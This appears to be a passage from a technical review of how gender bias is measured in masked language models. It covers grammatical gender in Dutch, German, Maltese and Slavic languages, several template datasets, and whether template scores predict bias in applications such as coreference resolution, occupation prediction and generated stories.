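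### An experiment that would decide the question

These studies either remove the overall surplus of men and the differences between professions together, or leave the training text as it is. To separate the effects, researchers would need to train masked models from scratch on texts that keep one imbalance and remove the other. The invented texts at the start of this section illustrate this. Text C has both imbalances. Text A removes only the differences between professions, by giving every profession C's overall ratio of three men to one woman. Text B divides each profession's odds of "he" in C by three, which removes the overall surplus but keeps the differences.

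With real text, the researchers would change the gender of people in existing sentences instead of adding copies, so that all versions have the same length. They would have to change names and nouns along with the pronouns, because otherwise "John" could still reveal the original gender. They would then measure the log-odds of "he" against "she" in many versions of "[MASK] is a [profession]" and "[MASK] goes to a [profession]". If coverage explains both parts of the preference, the results should be:

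| Training text | Overall male preference (a) | Profession-dependent association (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | present | present |
| Same share of men in every profession | present | near zero |
| Overall surplus of men removed | near zero | present |
| Both balanced | near zero | near zero |

Each text would need at least five training runs because scores differ so much between seeds. The small model that Trhlik and colleagues used takes about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, so all 20 runs would take about 600 hours, compared with more than 500 hours for a single run of the original BERT. Repeating the experiment with one full-sized model could then show whether the result depends on model size.

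If "he" remained more likely after the overall surplus of text about men was removed, the coverage explanation for RobBERT's control result would be less plausible, and the wording of the templates or the training procedure would be the next explanations to test. If the preference still varied by profession when "he" and "she" were equally common in sentences about each profession, that would suggest indirect links. For example, a model could still connect plumbers with men if the text described plumbers in words that it otherwise used mostly for men.

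## What changes in languages that mark gender on nouns?

The English words "nurse" and "plumber" have no grammatical gender, so if a model prefers different pronouns for them, the difference must come from what it has learned about the jobs. German and Dutch have separate nouns for men and women in many professions. A male nurse is a "Krankenpfleger" in German and a "verpleger" in Dutch, while a female nurse is a "Krankenpflegerin" or a "verpleegster". A model that completes "[MASK] is een verpleegster" with the Dutch word for "she" may only be following the grammar, so its answer is not evidence that it associates nursing with women.

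### One job, two nouns

Dutch speakers also call women "verpleger", which makes the unmarked noun look like a neutral choice. But the female noun affects who the unmarked one describes. Suppose a training text contains 100 sentences about nurses, with these invented numbers:

| | verpleger | verpleegster | Both nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Women | 20 | 60 | 80 |

A model that reproduces these counts gives "he" and "she" equal probability in "[MASK] is een verpleger", so a test with only this unmarked noun misses the association between nurses and women. The model always predicts "she" in "[MASK] is een verpleegster", so a test with only the female noun exaggerates the association. Only the two nouns together show the real ratio in the text, which is one male nurse to four female nurses. In a list that pairs "verpleegster" with "loodgieter" (plumber), a difference in grammar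 looks like a difference between jobs.

No single correction fixes this, because the use of female nouns varies by job and region. According to Klein and colleagues, speakers in the Netherlands increasingly use the unmarked noun for everyone. Female nouns remain common there for some jobs, such as "lerares" (female teacher), but speakers tend to avoid them for prestigious jobs, such as lawyer. Female nouns are more common and more accepted in Flanders.

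### The Dutch word for "she"

The Dutch "zij" and its unstressed form "ze" can each mean "she" or "they". Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020) left both words out when they translated WEAT and SEAT for *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*. They also used "man" and "vrouw" (woman) instead of "he" and "she" to define a gender direction. Their Dutch SEAT results were as inconsistent as the English ones. In both BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and RobBERT, SEAT showed a significant association of men with mathematics but not with science.

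The double meaning of "zij" ("she" or "they") matters most when a test uses the word's vector, which may partly represent the plural. In a fill-in-the-blank template, the verb shows which meaning applies. "Is" and "werkt" (works) are singular, so "zij" in "[MASK] is een verpleger" can only mean "she".

The two Dutch words for "she", "zij" and "ze", cause a separate problem, because "hij" (he) has no common second form at the start of a sentence. Suppose a model gives "hij" a probability of 40%, "zij" 10% and "ze" 20%. A test that looks up only "zij" finds "he" four times as likely as "she". Adding the probabilities of "zij" and "ze" corrects the ratio to about 1.3.

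### The same test in English and German

Bartl and colleagues built the Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions (BEC-Pro) to run one test in both languages. It has five templates:

- [person] is a [profession].
- [person] works as a [profession].
- [person] applied for the position of [profession].
- [person], the [profession], had a good day at work.
- [person] wants to become a [profession].

The 60 professions come from US labour statistics for 2019. Women hold 88% to 99% of the jobs in 20 of them, such as receptionist, about 1% to 3% in another 20, such as roofer, and about half in the remaining 20, such as photographer. Filling the sentence templates with these professions and 18 person words, including "he" and "my mother", gives 5,400 sentences in each language.

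For each sentence, Bartl and colleagues computed the logarithm from step 4 of the log probability bias score, which is positive if seeing the profession makes the person word more likely. The averages were:

| Professions | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
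| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the gender makeup of the workforce, and a reanalysis by Shrestha and colleagues confirmed this. The male score minus the female score rises by 2.17, from −1.18 for mostly female professions to 0.99 for mostly male ones. Bartl and colleagues interpret the negative score for women in balanced professions as a sign that the default worker is male. That conclusion depends on the prior, unlike the order of the three groups.

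Within a group, the scores follow the workforce less closely. "Housekeeper", "nurse" and "receptionist" lean strongly female, while "dental hygienist" and "speech-language pathologist" hardly lean at all. Yet women make up 96% of workers in the last two jobs and only 89% of housekeepers. BERT's associations seem to reflect how familiar a stereotype is as well as how many women do the job.

Bartl and colleagues then trained the English model further on Wikipedia passages in which they had swapped the gender of names and other words. This reduced the span from 2.17 to 0.58.

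In German, the span is only 0.03. Each person word appears with the profession noun of the same gender, so "meine Mutter" (my mother) is a "Feuerwehrfrau" (female firefighter) and a man is a "Feuerwehrmann". On average, the visible noun made female words about eight times as likely and male words about four times as likely, whatever the profession. Bartl and colleagues attribute this to the form of the noun. "Klempnerin" means a female plumber, however few women do the job, so the stereotype adds almost no information to the ending. The effect is weaker for men, perhaps because German speakers can also use the masculine noun for women.

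Two details of the German test complicate the scores. Bartl and colleagues hid "Mutter" but left the feminine "meine" visible, so the prior already contains information about gender. They also grouped the German nouns by US workforce shares, and a few translations changed the job. "Phlebotomist", someone who draws blood, became "Phlebologe", a doctor who treats veins. A few such cases can't explain a drop from 2.17 to 0.03, but German workforce figures would be better. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (2023) takes its occupations and gender ratios from the statistics offices of France, Norway, the UK and the US.

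The test always gives the German model a noun whose gender matches the person's, so a stereotype has little chance to affect the result. The German scores therefore don't show that the model has no stereotypes.

### Separating the subject from the suffix

Klein and colleagues varied the subject and the noun separately. They had trained their Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books totaling 26 million words. To find a gender direction, they took up to 200 contextual vectors for each word in a list of gendered words, such as "vader" (father) and "dame" (lady). They left out "zij" because it has two meanings. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the male vectors from the female ones and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the gender direction. The classifier was right for more than 92% of the vectors.

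The test consisted of 5,148 sentences such as "De vrouw is een verpleger" (The woman is a nurse). Klein and colleagues projected the profession's vector onto the gender direction and counted the result as correct if it fell on the same side as the subject. They called a job stereotypically female if women held more than half of such jobs in the 2024 Dutch statistics. This division is crude, since "kunstenaar" (artist) counts as a male job even though 41% of artists are women.

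The result was correct for 82.5% of the stereotypical pairs and 43.7% of the anti-stereotypical ones. For women in anti-stereotypical jobs, it was correct in 83% of cases when the noun had a female suffix, as in "directrice" (female director), and in 9% when the noun had no such suffix, as in "directeur".

The two overall figures mix different nouns, because women appear with both forms and men only with the unmarked one. The effects are easier to separate if one converts the accuracies into the share of vectors on the male side:

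| Subject and noun | Mostly female jobs | Mostly male jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Man, unmarked noun | 40% | 93% |
| Woman, unmarked noun | 40% | 91% |
| Woman, noun with female suffix | 3% | 17% |

The first two rows use the same nouns, and changing the subject from a man to a woman moves the share by at most two points. Changing the type of job moves it by more than 50 points. These nouns have no female suffix, so this difference is the study's best evidence of a stereotype. Adding the suffix lowers the share by 37 points for female jobs and 74 points for male ones.

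The choice of vector may partly explain why the subject has so little effect. BERT uses the last-layer vector at each position to predict the word there. When "loodgieter" is visible, the subject's gender doesn't help with that prediction, so training would do little to encode it in the vector.

Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate a word's form from its stereotype. Their gender direction reflects both words' endings and the contexts in which they occur. It comes partly from pairs such as "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen), and "kokkin" (female cook) has the same ending as "koningin", so its vector could fall on the female side because of the ending alone. As in the invented example, an unmarked noun such as "directeur" may look more male if the books call female directors "directrice". Klein and colleagues therefore describe the link between suffix and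 accuracy as a correlation and do not claim that the suffix alone causes it.

### Measuring grammar without people

One way to isolate grammatical gender is to use nouns for things, which have no sex. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) put about 6,000 such Spanish nouns and as many French ones into ten plain templates. They used the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors as a direction for grammatical gender, then removed that direction from the vectors of other words.

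This eliminated 96% to 99% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things, depending on the model. Pairs such as "profesor" and "profesora" (male and female teacher) kept 76% to 92% of their gap. Xiao and Li treat the remaining gap as social meaning that the method should preserve. But "profesora" means a female teacher, so the gap is not necessarily a stereotype. A better check would be whether the unmarked nouns for different jobs still differ after the removal, and whether those differences match the proportions of men and women in those jobs.

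Dutch nouns for things don't have masculine and feminine forms of this kind, so Klein and colleagues propose invented professions, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice". Because nobody has stereotypes about invented jobs, the difference between the two vectors should reflect only the form of the word. However, the endings are real, and BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces. The piece "-trice" could carry associations from words like "actrice" (actress), so a researcher would need invented words with many different endings.

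### Using the ending as the answer

A test can also make the model predict the ending. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) introduced GEST, a dataset of 3,565 sentences covering 16 stereotypes, such as "women are beautiful" and "men are leaders". Five translators wrote the sentences in the first person, making them neutral in English but gendered in Slovak. "I am emotional" becomes "Som emotívny" if a man is speaking and "Som emotívna" if a woman is.

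For masked models, Pikuliak and colleagues hide the gendered word and compare the probabilities of its masculine and feminine forms, which differ in meaning only by the speaker's gender. Comparing results for male stereotypes with those for female ones largely cancels out a general preference for masculine endings.

In four of five multilingual models tested in nine Slavic languages, the ratio of masculine to feminine forms was usually more than 1.2 times as high for male stereotypes as for female ones. The fifth, mBERT, was trained only on Wikipedia and showed little stereotyping or even the reverse.

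The models may respond to the topic of a sentence more than to its claim. Pikuliak and colleagues picked out 166 male-stereotype sentences that mention family, using words such as "children". In the Slavic models, the masculine-to-feminine ratio for these sentences was 1.27, closer to the 1.20 for female stereotypes than to the 1.47 for male ones.

Rowe and colleagues used machine translation to build EuroGEST from GEST. Of the 30 languages, 20 mark gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs. For these, the researchers put "The man said" and "The woman said" before each English sentence so that the translations would show both genders. If the two versions differed by no more than two letters in one word, they were kept as a pair. If the versions were identical, the researchers added a phrase such as "he said" or "she said" instead. This produced 14,538 pairs and 56,497 neutral sentences, and human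 translators agreed with the gender labels in 95.9% of a sample. The two-letter rule excludes pairs whose endings differ more, such as French "directeur" and "directrice", so the dataset is poorly suited to testing many profession nouns.

Rowe and colleagues found 13 of the 16 stereotypes consistently across their text-generating models. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Male stereotypes scored as more masculine than female ones whether the sentence marked gender with a grammatical ending, with "he said" or with "the man said". This is good evidence that grammatical endings did not create the pattern, although all the sentences come from the same English originals.

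Xiao and Li criticise EuroGEST for treating grammatical gender as if it were social gender. This objection would be serious for nouns like "luna", but it is weaker for sentences like "Som emotívna", where the adjective's ending shows that the speaker is a woman.

### Maltese templates

Maltese verbs also mark gender, as in "jaħdem" (he works) and "taħdem" (she works), so the verb would reveal a masked pronoun. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) therefore masked the profession instead, as in "[person] jaħdem bħala [MASK]" and its female equivalent. They translated their templates by hand from BEC-Pro, DisCo and the RobBERT study, then adjusted some of them. For example, in a sentence meaning "He never liked [MASK]", the model added the ending "-ha" (her) to the verb instead of predicting a noun, so they put the article "il-" (the) before the blank.

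The Maltese model BERTu gave these five answers first:

| Rank | He works as | She works as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tabib (doctor) | pijuniera (pioneer) |
| 2 | għalliem (teacher) | għalliema (teacher) |
| 3 | maxtrudaxxa (carpenter) | infermier (nurse) |
| 4 | avukat (lawyer) | segretarja (secretary) |
| 5 | pijunier (pioneer) | tabib (doctor) |

Galea and Borg see distinct differences between the occupations for men and women. Only one word, "tabib", is in both columns, but if the two forms of a noun count as the same job, three of the five jobs are in both. The remaining contrast, carpenter and lawyer against nurse and secretary, fits the stereotype, as does the higher rank of "doctor" for men. A method like DisCo, which counts words that depend on gender, could wrongly count "għalliema" as a stereotype.

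The predictions also change with the person's name. The top five occupations for "John" and its Maltese equivalent "Ġanni" have only "teacher" in common, which is less overlap than between "he" and "she". The list for "John" includes "doctor" and "lawyer", while the one for "Ġanni" includes "carpenter" and "fisherman". These lists come from a single template and don't include probabilities, so they are examples rather than a measurement. On the translated SEAT tests for gender, the average effect size was 0.53 for BERTu and 0.54 for mBERTu, its multilingual counterpart.

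Grammatical gender also makes it harder to balance the training text. When Galea and Borg swapped gendered words automatically, 25.5% of a sample of 200 swapped sentences contained grammatical errors. For example, replacing a noun with its female form leaves the verb masculine.

### Choosing nouns and templates

The safest nouns for a test have one form for everyone. Dutch has "leerkracht" (teacher) alongside "leraar" and "lerares", but Klein and colleagues note that such nouns are rare. The German equivalent, "Lehrkraft", is grammatically feminine even when it refers to a man, so its article could still make a model more likely to predict "she".

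When a profession has both a male and a female noun, researchers should compare jobs using nouns of the same gender, for example "[MASK] is een verpleger" (male nurse) with "[MASK] is een loodgieter" (plumber). They can use the female nouns separately to check whether the model follows the grammar, which RobBERT largely failed to do.

This comparison still leaves out the women whom the text calls "verpleegster". To include them, one can mask the profession instead and compare the combined probability of "verpleger" and "verpleegster" after "Hij werkt als" (He works as) with their combined probability after "Zij werkt als" (She works as). If the model splits either noun into several tokens, the test also needs a way to score multi-token words.

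In the control "[MASK] gaat naar een verpleegster" (goes to a nurse), the masked pronoun refers to the visitor and doesn't have to agree with the noun. The effects of grammar and stereotype should both disappear, so the control can't separate them.

A template can also describe the work without naming the profession, as in "[MASK] verzorgt patiënten" (cares for patients). This avoids gendered nouns and works in Dutch and German, where the verb is the same for men and women. It would not work in Maltese, or in the past tense in many Slavic languages. Such a template also tests a slightly different association, since many people who care for patients are not nurses.

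## Do template scores predict behaviour outside the test?

Researchers can compare template scores with facts about people, such as the share of women among nurses or the stereotypes that psychologists find in experiments. They can also compare the scores with how a model behaves in use, such as when it identifies whom a pronoun refers to or predicts a person's job from a biography. A score that closely matches the workforce can still fail to predict how an application treats men and women.

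### From a statement to a masked sentence

The most extensive comparison with facts about people comes from a psychologist. Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, used masked language models to study the society that wrote their training text. The test starts from a statement instead of a pair of words. To find out whether English text links men with careers and women with family, Bao wrote "Most [MASK] prioritize career goals" and "Most [MASK] prioritize family needs", and looked up the probabilities of "men" and "women" in both:

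$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p(\text{men}\mid\text{career})}{p(\text{men}\mid\text{family})}-\log\frac{p(\text{women}\mid\text{career})}{p(\text{women}\mid\text{family})}$$

If a model prefers "men" to "women" by the same factor in both sentences, the preference cancels. The family sentence therefore corrects for the model's overall preference, as the pronoun prior does, but without masking a second word. The score cannot detect an overall male preference, which Bao was not trying to measure.

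Bao ran 15 studies on 12 English models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and two models trained on Twitter posts. Three studies compare the scores with facts about jobs and first names. The others cover attitudes (such as liking flowers more than insects), stereotypes and beliefs about social change. Three of the stereotype studies repeat the gender tests from WEAT:

| Sentences compared | Effect size | Odds of the male word, first sentence relative to second |
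|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.02 | 4.2 times as high |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.44 | 1.9 times as high |
| Science and arts | 0.32 | 1.6 times as high |

All three effects are statistically significant. Their sizes are not comparable with WEAT's, because Bao divides the score by a theoretical standard deviation of 1.414 and WEAT divides by the spread of the words in the test. The last column shows the effect sizes converted back into odds.

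Whole statements can separate ideas that word lists mix together. Bao found similar effects for "are good at maths" (0.39) and "are interested in maths" (0.48). Both could be real stereotypes, or the models could be responding mainly to the word "maths". Testing "are bad at maths" would help to distinguish these explanations, since Stepanova and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 associated girls with being both good and bad at it. The attitude studies give better evidence that the verb matters. The models favoured flowers over insects when the choice was between "like" and "dislike" (0.37), but hardly at all when it was between "notice" and "ignore" (0.08).

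Another study masked the year in sentences such as "Most women took a job in the year [MASK]". The probability the models gave each year, relative to the same sentence about men, rose over the 20th century but not over the 19th. Bao interprets this as reflecting present-day beliefs about the past, because the models learned from recent text.

### Agreement with the workforce

Bao compared template scores for the 50 occupations that Caliskan and colleagues had used with the percentage of men in each job in the US in 2021. The scores, averaged over 12 models and four templates, correlated with these percentages at 0.74, which fits the English results of Bartl and colleagues. GloVe's static vectors did better on the same occupations, at 0.89. The masked models did better on first names. Across 3,644 names, they explained 73.5% of the variation in how male a name is, compared with 63.5% for GloVe.

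Bao advises against relying on one model, because the estimated reliability of a single model was only 0.28 in the occupation study, compared with 0.82 for the average of all 12. The advice is sensible, but 0.28 probably understates how well single models measure the gender of occupations. It describes agreement on the log probabilities of whole sets of filled sentences, so it also reflects differences in the probability each model gives to "he" or "man" in general. A measure with a reliability of 0.28 should not correlate with anything at much more than 0.53, the square root of 0.28. Yet the correlations for 39 of the 48 combinations of model and template exceeded 0.53, and RoBERTa's base version reached 0.80 with all four templates. The weakest combinations reached only 0.37, so the choice of model still matters.

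Agreement with such facts supports using a template test to measure culture, because the models' scores would not follow the workforce figures if the models had learned nothing about who does which job. For this purpose a stereotype in the model is useful data, and Bao prefers BERT to chat models partly because developers train chat models to avoid biased answers. The test measures the culture of the people who wrote the English encyclopedia articles, novels, news and tweets in the training text, and they are not a representative sample of any country.

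The same agreement cannot show harm, partly because a correlation ignores the size of the scores. Suppose one model's log-odds of "he" against "she" are −0.1 for a nurse, 0 for a clerk and 0.1 for a plumber, and another's are −3, 0 and 3. Both sets of scores correlate equally well with the gender balance of the workforce in those occupations. But "he" is 1.1 times as likely as "she" for the plumber in the first model and 20 times as likely in the second. Bao also standardizes the occupation scores within each model and template, which removes any overall male preference.

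Harm also depends on how people use the model. A model whose gender associations match the national workforce perfectly may still misidentify a particular female plumber as a man. The same associations may never affect the output of a model whose task has nothing to do with jobs.

### Pronouns in Wikipedia passages

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* includes an early attempt to connect a template score with an application. Kurita and colleagues used a dataset of Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people or to neither. They trained a small neural network to choose among these three answers using BERT's vectors for the pronoun and the two names.

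In the training data, 10.3% of male pronouns and 9.8% of female pronouns referred to neither person. The trained network assigned "neither" an average probability of 11.5% for male pronouns and 13.9% for female ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), and Kurita and colleagues attribute it to BERT because the training set had 1,000 pronouns of each gender.

However, equal numbers do not make the passages equally difficult. Wikipedia articles about women may mention more other people, or use pronouns in more complicated sentences. Swapping the gender of the names and pronouns in each passage would test this explanation, because the rest of the text would stay the same.

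To compare the network's behaviour with the log probability bias score, Kurita and colleagues sorted the passages into 20 topics. They scored each topic's most typical words in the template "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]", with "men" and "women" as targets, and then scored each passage based on its topics. The network tended to give "neither" more probability for a female pronoun when the passage's topics scored as more male (rank correlation 0.207).

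The paper's introduction calls the two "highly correlated", but a correlation of 0.207 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. The p-value is very small (4 × 10⁻¹¹) because the number of passages is large. The paper gives no matching correlation for male pronouns. If passages on male-leaning topics, such as sports, name more people, "neither" could become more likely for pronouns of both genders, and the correlation would have little to do with bias.

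### Occupations from biographies

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* tests whether models with higher template scores also treat men and women less equally in an application. It uses BiasInBios, a collection of English biographies. Researchers train a model to predict each person's occupation, then compare how often it is right for men and for women in the same occupation. If it identifies 80% of male surgeons but only 65% of female surgeons (invented numbers), the gap is 15 percentage points. Such a gap could matter in software that recommends candidates to employers.

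The team compared several template scores with the gap in the biographies and with two measures based on WinoBias. They used five models: the base and large versions of BERT, a multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Some correlations were strong, but they found "no tangible evidence" of a general link between bias in the pretrained models and bias in their applications.

Five models are too few to rule out a link. With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in either direction to be significant, so the comparison would usually miss even a true correlation of 0.7. The models also differ in size, training text and training method, any of which could affect the biography results independently of stereotypes. All five date from 2018 or 2019, and newer encoders such as ModernBERT (2024) would need their own comparison.

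The direction of the correlations is puzzling too. Most template scores correlated negatively with the gap in the biographies. The team calls this expected, because a higher value on the biography measure means more bias. But a higher SEAT effect size or log probability bias score normally also means more bias, so one would expect positive correlations. Unless the team reversed the sign of some scores, the models that looked more stereotyped in the template tests treated men and women more equally in the biographies. The paper recommends Tan and Celis's word-vector test partly because it correlates well with some measure of behaviour in use, but this is weak evidence because only five models were tested and the sign is unclear.

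### Changing the vectors on purpose

Comparing existing models leaves many differences uncontrolled. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) changed the bias in static word vectors and checked whether the bias of an application built on them changed too. They used word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of the word, so "childish" shares a component with "child".

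The researchers raised and lowered the bias in two ways. The first was to remove sentences from the training text, either ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or ones like "She was a talented analyst" to strengthen it. The second was to edit the trained vectors, moving stereotypical pairs of words apart or closer together. After each change, they ran WEAT, trained an application on the vectors, and measured how its precision and recall differed between groups. Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases the application finds.

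Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT gave no consistent prediction:

| Application | Relation between WEAT and unequal performance |
|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns in WinoBias, word2vec | moderate and positive |
| Resolving pronouns in WinoBias, fastText | no significant correlation |
| Detecting hate speech in English tweets | for recall, positive after editing vectors and negative after editing text; none for precision |
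| Detecting hate speech against women in Spanish tweets | no positive correlation |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of five models, because the researchers changed the bias deliberately and many times. But it comes from static vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about fill-in-the-blank scores. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the relation to be less clear in contextual models, because those models also split words into pieces.

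The one positive result for pronouns may have occurred because WinoBias and the career version of WEAT both concern jobs. Moving the vectors for female words closer to those for certain career words therefore directly helps the application choose the right person when a sentence goes against the stereotype. Detecting hate speech depends on insults and threats, which the WEAT lists do not cover.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested this explanation by taking the words for WEAT from the application tests. The correlations with WinoBias were moderate to high, while those with hate speech detection stayed near zero. Matching the words therefore helps when an application depends on the association they measure. But a WEAT score of zero does not guarantee unbiased behaviour, because performance on WinoBias still differed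 by about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with vectors that scored zero.

The choice of sentences can matter as much as the choice of words. An earlier study had found a strong correlation between a measure of bias inside language models and behaviour in an application, but it had computed both on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the internal measure on WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). A strong correlation on shared data may therefore be weak evidence that a score from separate templates will predict behaviour in the same application.

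### Short prompts and long answers

People now use language models mostly to write text, and a short test may not predict what a longer text contains. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares short "trick tests" with RUTEd ("realistic use and tangible effects") evaluations, which are closer to ordinary use. All the models tested generate text from left to right, so the results are only indirect evidence about BERT.

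The short test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities of male and female words as the next word. For the longer tasks, the models wrote:

- bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation
- descriptions of imaginary users of a product, which designers call personas
- short reading exercises for learners of English

The researchers used the 40 occupations from WinoBias and had each model write at least 30 texts for each occupation in each task. They classified a text as male or female by the majority of its pronouns. They computed three scores for the short test and the longer tasks. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female results, regardless of direction. Skew is the average lean towards men. Stereotype is the average lean towards the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation.

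The study covers nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the probabilities that the short test requires. For the remaining seven, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, the rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks were:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

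The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is significant. With seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the table cannot rule out a moderate link, especially for skew in stories and personas. But someone choosing a model needs a test that works with only a few candidates, and this one did no better than chance. On every score, the short test ranked the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the least biased of the three sizes, but only three of the nine results from the longer tasks agreed.

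The template's wording may be part of the problem. English sentences rarely continue "accountant is" with "he" or "his", so the score depends on words to which the model assigns very low probabilities. A pronoun fits more naturally in "[MASK] is an accountant". Lum and colleagues tried ten versions of the short prompt on the Llama models, and the scores still correlated poorly with those from the longer texts across occupations. A single bad wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the result applies only to prompts of this type.

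The longer tasks did not predict each other either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. A realistic task is therefore no better than a template as a general measure of bias if the model will be used for a different task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a similar shift in the wider literature towards treating bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

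### When a cheap test is useful

Random variation could explain some of the weak correlations, because it lowers a correlation even when the underlying link is strong:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{template}}\,R_{\text{application}}}$$

Each R is the reliability of a measurement, the share of its variation that is not random. If both reliabilities are 0.6 and the true correlation is 0.8 (invented numbers), researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging over templates, training runs and texts would bring the observed correlation closer to the true one. Until someone does this, the low correlations still describe what a user can expect from a single run of a test.

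The main argument for template tests is that they directly measure what a model has learned and require little computation. Bao reports that a BERT model can process 500 to 900 sentences a minute on an ordinary processor. Lum and colleagues needed 3,600 generated texts for each Llama model, compared with 40 short prompts. They also defend the continued use of standard benchmarks, partly because a model's word probabilities can show something it has learned that complex prompts fail to bring out.

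This defence holds when the claim is about the model's associations. A template test can show whether retraining changed the probability of "she" for a plumber, as long as the test sentences differ from those used in retraining. The defence also applies to programs that use nearly the same prediction, such as one that suggests a pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. It is weaker once developers train the model further on another task, because the new examples can strengthen or weaken the original association, or teach the model to do the task without it.

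The developer of a program that sorts job applications would have to compare its errors for equally qualified men and women. A template test could help plan that comparison by identifying the occupations where the model leans most strongly toward one gender, so that the developer can collect more applications from women in those fields. A small lean would not be a reason to leave an occupation out of the comparison.
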